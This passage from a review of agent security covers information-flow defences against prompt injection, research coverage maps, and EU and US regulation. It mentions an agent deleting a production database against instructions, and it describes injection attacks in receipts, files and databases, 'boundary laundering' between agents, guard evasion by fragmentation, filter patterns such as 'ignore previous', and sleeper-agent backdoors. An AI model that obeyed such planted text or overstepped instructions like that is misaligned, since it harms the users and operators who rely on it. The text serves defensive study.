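| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
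| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policy checks provide the security, since they also reduced successful injections against the basic agent to zero. Averaged over the four parts, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them. FIDES recovered some of this loss by hiding untrusted data, completing 50% with the checks. With the o1 reasoning model, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. With GPT-4o, FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks, partly because GPT-4o handled variables badly. Switching to o1 raised FIDES's score on those tasks from 41% to 68%.

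The zeros need some qualification. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful injections against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected and reclassified them. Of the cases they reclassified across all the agents, some involved actions the policy permitted, and others changed only the wording of the agent's output. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An organization deploying the system has no list of the fields attackers will use, and if it labels an attacker-writable field as trusted, the policy will allow the attack.

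### Successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for a small programming language in which people or models can write agents. The proof covers every program in the language, including code that a model generates while the agent runs. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and the theorem is about the actual interpreter that calls the model. The guarantee is "termination-insensitive", meaning untrusted input may affect whether a run finishes. If every run finishes, untrusted input does not change the probabilities of protected outcomes at all. Hidden text in a receipt could therefore stop a legitimate refund but could not redirect it.

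This result comes closest to treating the model as untrusted. Even a fully compromised model cannot write a plan that gets past the tools' label checks, provided the plan contains no endorsement, an explicit instruction to relabel untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues allowed endorsement in their agent, Randori, because some tasks are impossible without it. Randori first practises in a simulated world, where no attacker can influence the tool results, and then runs the finished plan in the real one. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

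Both successful attacks worked the same way. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Forbidding endorsement blocked this attack but also blocked legitimate files. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5% without endorsement.

CaMeLoT, the system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a CaMeL plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through them. A rule for payments can be written as

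$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path", and "tainted" means that untrusted data influenced the value. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample and the model tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about what must happen eventually, such as closing or escalating every ticket, which CaMeL's checks on individual calls cannot express naturally. CaMeLoT handles loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

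Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. They asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly treated the instruction as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Chu's help-desk agent would do the same if it passed its contaminated summary to the billing agent.

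The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gain over CaMeL on each agent is small here, but the Slack example shows that an attacker who targets the handover between agents can get past that defense. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, although the loss is modest for the strongest models.

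### Requested and enforced policies

All these systems enforce their policies in code, unlike the "Pretty Please" rules in prompts that Baracaldo criticises. Baracaldo's September 2026 framework, "From Alignment to Access Control", sorts policies by how precise they are as well as by how reliably the system enforces them. With examples from the shop, it looks like this:

| Policy | Enforced by code | Left to a model |
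|---|---|---|
| Concrete, such as "never refund more than the price" | The best choice | A mistake, because code could enforce it |
| Fuzzy, such as "do not flatter or mislead the customer" | No known method | The best available choice |

Baracaldo blames that mistake for failures like the one at Replit, in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. An access control could have enforced those instructions.

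Baracaldo recommends enforcing concrete policies with a design from conventional security that has three separate parts. An enforcement point intercepts each action, a decision point determines whether to allow it, and an information point stores the policies. In the shop, the code in front of the refund tool would intercept the call and pass it to a policy function for a decision. The shop could then change its refund limit without changing the assistant.

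Conseca, one of the systems Baracaldo reviews, is harder to classify because it enforces policies with deterministic code but has a language model write them for each situation. The code will reliably enforce whatever the model wrote, including a bad rule. Models that enforce access rules can also be fooled. An attack called FragFuse defeated all three model-based guards its designers tested by splitting a forbidden instruction into harmless-looking fragments in an agent's memory.

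Policies may also conflict. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent that isn't allowed to send email but should alert an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. Labels can't resolve that conflict, so someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority or leave the choice to the model.

### What the guarantees leave to the model

A payment policy protects only payments, so a false or harmful answer can pass its checks. The poison recipe, for example, needs no tool, and the customer's request for it is trusted. Untrusted text can also distort an answer without breaking a rule. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction for the isolated model to write an empty summary. FIDES prevents the email from determining the agent's actions, but the user still gets an empty summary. A stricter policy could also require tool-call arguments to be trusted, but the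 agent could not then send summaries of outside email.

The model can also choose badly among permitted actions. If it has learned to close tickets without solving them, it can do so using trusted data and with permission to close tickets. In one AgentDojo task, FIDES had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction's subject line was hidden in a variable, so the model judged by the amount alone and changed the password. This broke no policy and the benchmark counted it as a success, but the same reasoning would lock out a customer who had made a large, legitimate purchase.

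The hardest cases involve judgement that nobody has written into a policy. In the attack that succeeded against Randori, the user had asked the agent to pay what the file said, so the agent would have had to notice that the payment looked wrong in order to refuse. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and that CaMeL's designers considered it outside their threat model. Direct prompt injection and malicious tool descriptions are also outside the threat model, because the systems treat both sources as trusted.

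Where no rule applies, the shop has to rely on the model's training or on a person who checks its work.

### Are the policies worth their cost?

Critics object that these systems prevent too much useful work. CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed, and Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, another system with enforced policies, which went from completing 15 of 21 Slack tasks to completing 8. When Wang and colleagues tested tasks in which the agent must act on what it finds, defences that act while the agent runs cost up to three times as much as an undefended agent, and some refused so early that the agent was unusable for complex tasks. Shahriar and colleagues also found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens.

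Someone also has to write the policies and label the data. FIDES needed only three general policies for AgentDojo, which suggests that the policies can be short. Labelling seems to take more work, because the shop would have to decide who can write to each field that its tools return, and revise the labels whenever a supplier changed a tool.

Some designers openly accept the loss of usefulness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper by 11 researchers who deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" and consider the trade-off valuable. This trade-off is sensible for the shop, which doesn't need an assistant that can follow any instruction it finds in a document.

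Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, give a more ambitious reply. They say the usual comparison is unfair because it gives the undefended agent a free hand, whereas real agents often have to ask a person before any consequential action. If labels show that an action is safe from injection, the agent can skip the question. They therefore counted the approvals that each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. They also measured how many tasks it finished without any approval. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, adds to FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With the o3-mini model, the results were:

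| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels make an agent more useful. The argument is persuasive for a company that already requires approvals, but less so for one that lets its agent act alone and accepts the risk, because it has no approvals to eliminate. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that labels can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. A person who approves each payment may catch the model's own mistakes, but if labels replaced those approvals, they would no longer see the payments that pass automatically.

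PRUDENTIA further reduces the number of approvals by asking users to endorse data instead of individual actions. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. However, if the email also contained a hidden eleventh task, that task would run too. The safety of endorsement therefore depends on how well the user can check the text. The customer who forwarded the PDF receipt, for example, could not see the white text in it.

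The amount of human review that enforcement requires depends heavily on the task. The shop's own records can supply the order, the amount and the card for a refund, so most refunds could run automatically under strict labels. An assistant that pays any attached invoice as written would need a person's approval or endorsement for almost every payment.

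## How gaps in coverage are found, and which gaps appear

A shop that has a refund cap, a guard model and labels on its data still needs to know which attacks none of them address. Researchers look for such gaps across the whole field by drawing a coverage map. They make a grid from a taxonomy, put each study or defence in the squares it concerns, and see which stay empty.

For the shop, the rows might be the model, the memory and the refund tool, and the columns might be immediate harm and delayed harm. A filter for incoming tickets would go in the square for the model and immediate harm. The refund cap would go in both squares of the refund tool's row, because it works no matter how long ago the attack began. The square for memory and delayed harm, where the help-desk fraud belongs, would be empty.

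### 116 papers on 28 squares

Chu drew such a map from LASM's seven layers and four time classes. Chu searched four databases, found 1,634 records and kept 116 papers, mostly on attacks. Some papers belong in more than one square, so the map has 144 assignments of papers to squares. Chu then listed 15 classes of defence, with the layers and time classes each is said to cover.

In the table, the first number in each square is the number of papers and the second is the number of defence classes.

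| Layer | Immediate | Within a session | Across sessions | Drift or dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 13 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Cognitive | 9 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Memory | 8 / 2 | 9 / 2 | 6 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| Tool execution | 13 / 4 | 8 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| Coordination | 7 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Ecosystem | 8 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Governance | 5 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 2 |

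Chu's main finding is that the six cells that pair the top three layers with the two slowest time classes hold 9 of the 144 assignments (6.3%). An even spread would put about 31 there.

Most of that shortfall comes from two separate shortages. Only 38 of the 144 assignments concern the top three layers, and only 39 concern the two slowest classes. If the two shortages were unrelated, 144 × (38/144) × (39/144) ≈ 10.3 assignments would fall in both groups, close to the actual nine. Researchers neglect the upper layers and slow attacks, but they don't seem to avoid the combination in particular. A funder could therefore narrow the gap by supporting work on slow attacks at any layer.

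Even the nine assignments overstate the coverage. Chu concedes that two of the three papers in the square for governance and slow threats are about alignment in the model's weights and only have implications for governance. The two are *Sleeper Agents* and *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The latter dates from 2019, although the search was supposed to start in 2021.

### The seven squares without a defence

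Chu counts seven squares with no listed defence and says that three of them contain documented attacks. Chu's table lists papers in six of the seven: nine, four and six in three foundation-layer squares, three in a tool execution square, and one each in a coordination square and an ecosystem square. These counts include surveys, benchmarks and defence papers, so some of the six may not contain attacks. But three is too low, because Chu puts published backdoor attacks in the foundation layer's dormant square, which has no listed defence and is not among the three.

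Chu also concludes that defences are missing where research is missing, but only three of the seven squares lie in the neglected corner of the grid. Another three are in the foundation layer, which has more papers than any other layer.

The governance layer is harder to interpret. Chu's list of research gaps says that its square for slow threats has no defence, but Chu's list of defences includes two for that square. These are monitoring of behaviour over time and interpretability tools, which try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Both lists can be right if the first counts only working defences and the second counts claimed ones. But Chu admits that nobody has validated any of the listed defences against drift or dormant attacks, so by the stricter standard the whole last column would be empty, and the map would have ten undefended squares instead of seven.

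### Why the foundation layer looks undefended

LASM's foundation layer has three classes of defence: safety training, further training on known attacks, and filters on input and output. According to Chu, all three address only immediate threats. The layer's other squares therefore contain no defences, although 19 assignments fall in them.

The gap is real for dormant backdoors, since safety training can leave them in place and no current method removes them reliably. But the zero also depends on which layer Chu assigns each defence to. Chu's defence against a sleeper agent includes inspecting the model's weights, which Chu defines as part of the foundation layer. Yet the list of defences puts interpretability tools under the cognitive and governance layers, where they count for all four time classes. Listing them under the foundation layer as well would fill its three empty squares without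 making any backdoor easier to find.

Chu's limiting of safety training to one time class is also questionable. The reason given is that training fails against optimised strings and unfamiliar attacks, but this makes it weak without confining it to one class. A model applies its training every time it runs, whether a hostile instruction arrived a second ago or has been in memory for six weeks. Han's warnings about contaminated memory helped only because the model took them into account, which is a reason to think training may help against delayed attacks.

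### Testing attacks that wait

Chu reviewed ten benchmarks for agent security and found that none tests attacks that cross sessions, drift, or lie dormant. Chu argues that progress against slow attacks is "structurally unmeasurable" without such a test.

This claim is too strong for backdoors, since Chu elsewhere cites BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for them. BackdoorLLM might not count because it tests models rather than agents, but Chu's ten include HarmBench, a test of jailbreaks that doesn't involve tools either.

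Researchers have measured attacks on agent memory and defences against them in different tests, so the results can't be compared. Chu reports that the MINJA attack planted its entry in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. A-MemGuard, a defence that accepts an entry only if several sources agree, stopped more than 95% of attacks and slowed the system by about 15%. The MINJA figure also measures only how often the entry got in, while a shop would want to know how often it later caused a bad refund.

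Chu therefore recommends tests with at least five session changes between planting an instruction and trying to exploit it. For the support assistant, a tester could hide a false refund rule in a PDF, run several ordinary tickets in separate sessions, and then ask for the refund. The tester should also count the legitimate notes that the defence rejects. Chu gives the example of a defence that no company could use because it flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, even though it stops 95% of attacks.

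Chu's search ended in April 2026, so it excludes any later benchmarks. Baek and colleagues, whose review covers 2022 to 2026, examined 11 benchmarks and 22 studies that had carried out attacks on agents and released code, prompts or data. They found that persistent and long-running threats received less coverage than attacks on reasoning, memory and tools in a single agent. This is a milder finding than Chu's, which reported no coverage, and they warn that the gaps describe their selection and not the whole field. Ten of the 11 benchmarks also come from studies connected with the same group of papers, so the benchmarks and the studies are not independent evidence. Their review supports Chu's view that researchers test slow attacks less, at least among studies with public materials.

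### Where defences for MCP cluster

Rostamzadeh and colleagues mapped defence tools instead of papers. They compared 13 tools with the 49 attacks in their MCP taxonomy and calculated the share of each layer's attacks that each tool covers. The last column below averages these shares over the 13 tools.

| Layer with primary responsibility | Attacks | Best single tool | Average tool |
|---|---|---|---|
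| Model provider and alignment | 9 | 44% | 16% |
| Host | 13 | 38% | 14% |
| Client | 11 | 36% | 12% |
| Server | 6 | 50% | 24% |
| Transport | 4 | 50% | 8% |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | 100% | 26% |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that protection clusters around tools and leaves gaps in the host, transport and supply chain. The figures support this for the host and especially for transport, where ten of the 13 tools cover nothing. They don't support it for the supply chain, which has the highest average coverage and is the only layer that a single tool covers completely. When Rostamzadeh and colleagues discuss these figures, they describe the registry as one of the best-protected layers. The client layer has a lower average than the host, but they leave it out of their list of main gaps.

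The detailed table does not match the summary either. It lists 11 tools as covering tool poisoning, a registry-layer attack, but the summary shows only nine tools with any coverage of that layer. It also lists MindGuard as the only tool that covers memory poisoning, an alignment-layer attack, but the summary shows MindGuard with 0% coverage of that layer. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide for buyers, particularly for the transport layer, where a single attack accounts for 25 percentage points.

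"Coverage" here means that a tool is in a position to detect, block or limit an attack. Rostamzadeh and colleagues did not run the attacks. They also scored each tool separately, so the table doesn't show the combined coverage of two tools. The two tools that score 44% in the alignment layer each cover four of its nine attacks, so together they could cover anywhere from four to eight, depending on how much they overlap.

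Alignment is the primary defence point for nine of the 49 attacks, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, memory poisoning and backdoors. Each attack also has a secondary defence point, but the coverage table sorts attacks by the primary one, so it doesn't show how often alignment is secondary.

The 44% describes how well outside products deal with attacks that Rostamzadeh and colleagues consider the model provider's job. All 13 defences are products that a company adds around a model, such as scanners, gateways and guard models. None is the training of the main model, so the figure is not a score for alignment training, and even excellent training would leave every number in the table unchanged.

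### An experiment on separate defences

An experiment can replace a claim of coverage with a result. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, ran one in which simple programs imitated the web interface of an LLM application. There was no model behind them. One program had no defences, and the others had the following:

- The refusal filter looked for eight patterns of text, such as "ignore previous", and answered with a fixed refusal.
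- The budget controls capped the length of replies, allowed only one model, and limited each sender to five requests a second.
- The full set combined these with a login for the list of tools and a filter that removed credentials from text.

Maiorano added each family of defences to a bare program instead of removing it from a full set. This shows what each family does alone, but not whether it is redundant once the others are in place.

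An automated scanner sent 17 attack probes from five of OWASP's 2025 categories and counted "findings", or signs that an attack had worked. One probe could produce several findings.

| OWASP category | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
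| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Ten repetitions gave identical counts, as one would expect from programs that always respond in the same way.

A limit on length or cost can't recognise a jailbreak, although the table, read literally, suggests that budget controls solve four of the five problems, including prompt injection. The scanner sent its probes so fast that the rate limit cut it off before some of them could succeed. An attacker who sent requests more slowly would not have been cut off. Maiorano warns that if a company later raised the limit for a busy customer, it could bring back a leak it thought it had fixed.

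The result for excessive agency also covers less than the category's name suggests. The probes checked whether an outsider could see the application's tools without logging in, and whether those tools could do things such as send email. Requiring a login fixes that, but it would not have stopped hidden text in a receipt from making the shop's own assistant refund £900.

### Three hundred paraphrases

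Maiorano then used a larger set of 60 attack prompts and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in five ways, avoiding its original trigger words. This time the requests were slow enough to stay under the rate limit. The refusal filter blocked the following:

| Category | Original prompts blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
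| The other three | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 |
| All | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |

Paraphrasing clearly weakened the filter, although five versions of one prompt are not five independent tests, so the evidence is weaker than 300 independent tests would provide. The larger drop came from changing the test set. The filter had eliminated every prompt injection finding in the 17-probe test, but it caught only a fifth of the prompt injections in the larger set, even before they were reworded. A team that relied on the short test could have marked prompt injection, the top risk on OWASP's list, as covered by a filter that missed most examples of it.

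Maiorano also concludes that budget controls resist paraphrasing, because their block rate did not fall. That rate was already zero for the original prompts, so it could not have fallen. A cap on reply length should work however the request is worded, but this test doesn't demonstrate it.

To test whether alignment helps, Maiorano put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences. The block rates were identical to those with the filter alone. Maiorano reports that alignment added nothing measurable beyond the filter, but does not conclude that alignment is weak in general. The filter stayed in front of the model throughout, so the experiment never tested alignment alone.

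The filter let 54 original prompts and 295 paraphrases through to Gemini, and no reply counted as a refusal. The scoring may explain this better than the model's training does. Apart from two error codes, a reply counted as a block only if it contained the phrase "cannot help with that", which was the filter's wording. If Gemini had refused in other words, Maiorano's program would have recorded a successful attack. Some prompts may also not have needed a refusal, since a model can safely answer a request for a secret key by making one up or explaining that it has none. A better test would remove the filter and have people, or a well-checked classifier, judge whether each reply did any harm.

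### What an empty square can mean

Chu alone decided which square each of the 116 papers belonged in, with no second coder. Chu tested the main finding by dropping papers and moving assignments at random, and the neglected corner's share stayed between about 5% and 8%. But random changes can't reveal a consistent bias in the original assignments, as Chu acknowledges.

When a paper's classification was in doubt, Chu chose the lower layer and the faster time class, which biased the results away from the corner that turned out to be empty. Chu also admitted recent papers with few citations only if they addressed a thinly studied area, which biased the results toward filling gaps. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger.

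Chu's own worked example, which assigns *Sleeper Agents* to four squares, shows how much the coding depends on judgement. One square is in the cross-session class, which Chu's rules reserve for attacks that write to memory, but this attack doesn't write to memory. Another is in the governance layer, but the rules count only a paper's main contribution, and Chu says the paper treats governance only as discussion. A second coder who followed the written rules would probably leave out both squares.

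A square can also be empty because the relevant papers are filed elsewhere. No paper appears under dormant threats to the ecosystem layer, for example. Chu lists backdoored models among that layer's main threats but filed the papers on backdoors under other layers.

A coverage map also does not measure severity. Chu describes an inverse correlation between research effort and the severity of threats, but gives no severity scores to correlate with the paper counts. The two real incidents Chu uses to validate LASM, the postmark-mcp package and the GitHub Copilot flaw, fall outside the neglected corner. OWASP's ranking at least combined expert votes with recorded incidents. A square may have few papers because the attack is new, hard to study, or rarely works. Conversely, immediate attacks on tools have 13 papers and more classes of defence (four) than any other square, but prompt injection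 is still a serious problem.

The shop would learn more from a map of its own application. In each square it could record the control, the date of the last test, the attack used and the result, leaving the square blank if it had only a supplier's assurance. It would still have to trace each attack from one square to the next. If the shop had no defence for its memory, a false rule could stay there for months and lead to bad advice or a wrongly approved £45 refund, but the refund cap in another square would still block a £900 refund.

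## Who is responsible for each layer in law and standards

The shop can't complete such a map on its own, because it did not train the model and may have bought its refund tool from a payment company. Chu describes a harmful action by an agent as the end of a chain that runs from developer to operator, user, agent and tools, where no link is obviously to blame. Attackers can exploit this by designing attacks whose cause is hard to determine.

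Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, divides responsibility by what each party controls. Developers train the model and work to make it resist injection and memory poisoning. Deployers, such as the shop, isolate the agent, limit its permissions, check its inputs and outputs, and keep logs. Users decide how much access to grant. This is close to MCP-DPT's ownership rule, except that the brief defines tool providers but assigns them no tasks. That omission is odd because, according to the brief, a compromised tool can both run malicious code and inject instructions.

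### Who could have stopped the refund

In the case of the hidden text that sent £900 to a dishonest seller's card, each party had different options:

| Part of the application | Who controls it | What could have stopped the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Model provider | Training the model to ignore instructions in attachments |
| Context and memory | Shop | Labelling the PDF as untrusted and keeping its text out of payment decisions |
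| Permissions | Shop | A refund cap or an employee's approval |
| Refund tool | Payment company | Refusing to pay more than the original charge, or to pay a different card |
| Tool packages | Suppliers and registries | Nothing, because the attack did not change a package |
| Ticket | Customer | Very little, because the text was invisible |

The shop and the payment company could have blocked this refund with a few lines of code, while the model's provider could only have made it less likely.

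Other parties may be responsible in other cases. If the help-desk fraud involved a genuine order, only the seller could find out that nobody had returned the goods. If the assistant closes unsolved tickets when no attacker is involved, the provider may have trained that habit into the model, but the shop is the one that can read the tickets.

The Forum also reports that an agent is most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. One proposed rule of thumb for deployers is never to allow all three at once. The shop's assistant has all three. Splitting it into separate agents would protect customer records, but it might not stop the refund, which needs only untrusted text and a payment tool.

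### What binds the model's provider

Suppose the shop also sells to customers in France, so the EU's AI Act applies. The Act's strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most powerful capabilities and can spread at scale. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers of these models must test them against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the models and their physical infrastructure.

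These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can obtain access to a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the duties apply whether a provider offers its model alone or inside another product. A provider therefore can't dismiss a weakness just because it appeared in the shop's assistant. One wrongful refund is not a systemic risk, but a flaw that let the same hidden sentence work in thousands of shops would be closer to one.

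Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The part on systemic risk, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers models, not the systems built on them. But signatories accept that their risk assessments should consider the system architecture and surrounding software, as far as they can foresee them. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

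Article 55 does not mention alignment training. A provider may use such training to reduce a systemic risk, and adversarial testing may show how well it works, but the article does not require a specific level of resistance to injection.

Two American state laws also impose duties on frontier developers, but not on the shop. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

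SB 53 comes closer than Article 55 to naming misalignment. Among other incidents, developers must report a model deceiving them to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase catastrophic risk. The Claude intrusions during security tests would probably not qualify under that heading, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

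### What binds the shop and its suppliers

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to whole systems, but only those the Act classes as high-risk. These must be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. An amendment in July 2026 delayed its start date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

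An assistant that refunds kettles does not seem to fall into any of these areas. If the shop adapted it to screen job applicants, it probably would, and the shop would legally be a "provider". CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European cybersecurity standard, repeats the Act's definition of the term, which includes any company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so the shop would qualify even if another company trained the model.

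Fine-tuning is less likely to bring new duties. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model does not automatically take on all the obligations of the model's provider, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the shop fine-tuned the model on polite emails and this weakened its refusals, the shop might have no duty to repeat the provider's safety tests, and the provider might never learn of the change.

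Supervision can also be divided by layer. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for supervising a system when one provider develops both the system and its general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That rule does not cover a company that builds on another provider's model, so different authorities may examine the model and the system.

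Suppliers of tools have a newer duty under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Constantin reports that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn their national response team of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Penalties reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

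Constantin points out that this law governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. If attackers exploited a flaw in the payment company's software, that company might have to report it. But if the shop had given its assistant permission to refund any amount, the same loss might involve no product flaw to report. The reporting duty also does little to stop a supplier like the one behind postmark-mcp, since someone who plants malicious code is unlikely to report it.

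### What the standards add

CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, would turn Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph into detailed requirements. The public consultation ran until 15 July 2026, according to the German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft has about eleven pages of measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Threats to generative models, including LLMs, take up about one page.

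The draft's definition of an adversarial example also fits prompt injection poorly. It requires "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", such as noise added to an image, and a paragraph of hidden instructions is hardly a small perturbation. The AI Act's wording, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", fits the receipt much better. The page on generative models may close this gap, but a company that relied on the definition alone could leave the shop's main threat out of its tests.

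The draft covers the model, its data and how the model interacts with its surroundings, but leaves conventional computer security to other standards. It defines cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties, so alignment training could count as a measure against their attacks. The definition does not cover a model that misbehaves without an attacker.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers both the model and the application. It grew out of the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The code's introduction justifies separate rules for AI by listing risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, which affect the training data and the documents an application reads. The list does not include misalignment.

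NIST is adapting its general security guidance to AI. A concept paper from August 2025 proposes "overlays", selections of controls from its catalogue SP 800-53 for particular uses of AI, including separate ones for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. A draft profile from December 2025 applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Both suit the parts the shop controls, such as permissions, logs and suppliers. The catalogue's fifth revision, from 2020, has no control for alignment training, so the overlays have little to draw on for that layer.

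OWASP (2026) announced in September that the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcement, had been donated to its generative AI project. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how policies work through them while the agent runs. Hooks are points where outside code can inspect or stop an action. The shop could write its refund rule once, attach it to the hook before the refund tool, and keep the rule if the shop moved to another agent framework.

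The standard covers the agent's actions and the records of them, but not training. It also can't set the shop's refund limit.

Of these documents, the Forum's brief most clearly treats training as a security control. It lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and instruction hierarchies as model-level controls, and includes accidental harm from misaligned actions in agent security. It still recommends limits outside the model's reasoning that no text in its context can override.

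### Do the rules miss tools, memory and multiple agents?

Chu claims that neither the AI Act nor its technical standards address attacks that arrive through tool outputs, persist in memory or emerge from coordination among agents. Chu quotes Article 15 as requiring resilience against attempts to alter a system's "use or performance", but the official wording is "use, outputs or performance", and a tool call is an output. Article 15 also does not limit the route an attack may take.

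The table below shows how much the article's general wording covers for a high-risk system. The middle column is an interpretation of the text, and courts may interpret it differently.

| Problem | Wording that seems to cover it | What the article omits |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a document or tool result | Third parties' attempts to alter outputs; inputs designed to cause a mistake | Any mention of tools, or a required success rate |
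| A false rule in memory | The same wording, and security throughout the lifecycle | Rules for tracing or deleting memory entries |
| A hijacked agent that misleads another agent | The same wording | Which agent's provider must act |
| Harm from several agents with no attacker | Errors or faults that arise from interaction with other systems | A firm standard, since systems need only be "as resilient as possible" |

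Chu is therefore right that the article gives engineers little specific help, but wrong to treat these attacks as unaddressed. A direct injection may be harder to bring under the article than a hidden one, because the article refers to "unauthorised third parties" and a customer typing into the chat is authorised to use it, though not to rewrite the returns policy.

Chu also describes the Act's rules for general-purpose models as covering training data and copyright, which leaves out Article 55's provisions on adversarial testing and incident reports. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, tool use and autonomy can help determine whether a model counts as a systemic risk. The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents, but calls this view preliminary.

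The larger gap is in scope, because the Act classifies systems by use and, as Chu correctly notes, agents are not a separate high-risk category. The kettle assistant could have memory, tools and a billing agent to talk to and still fall outside Article 15. Since August 2026 the Act's transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people, but telling a customer that the assistant is an AI does not protect the refund tool.

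For high-risk agents, the law may demand more than developers can deliver. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This is hard to reconcile with Chu's description of a "regulatory vacuum". The paper advises providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This would also be a good start for companies with no legal duty to make one.

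Chu's vacuum consists of four missing rules, and existing law partly fills some of them:

- **Logs.** Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but not in enough detail to guarantee that someone could reconstruct every step an agent took. Chu cites a test by Garcia and colleagues in which every agent framework lost at least 30% of the evidence about causes.
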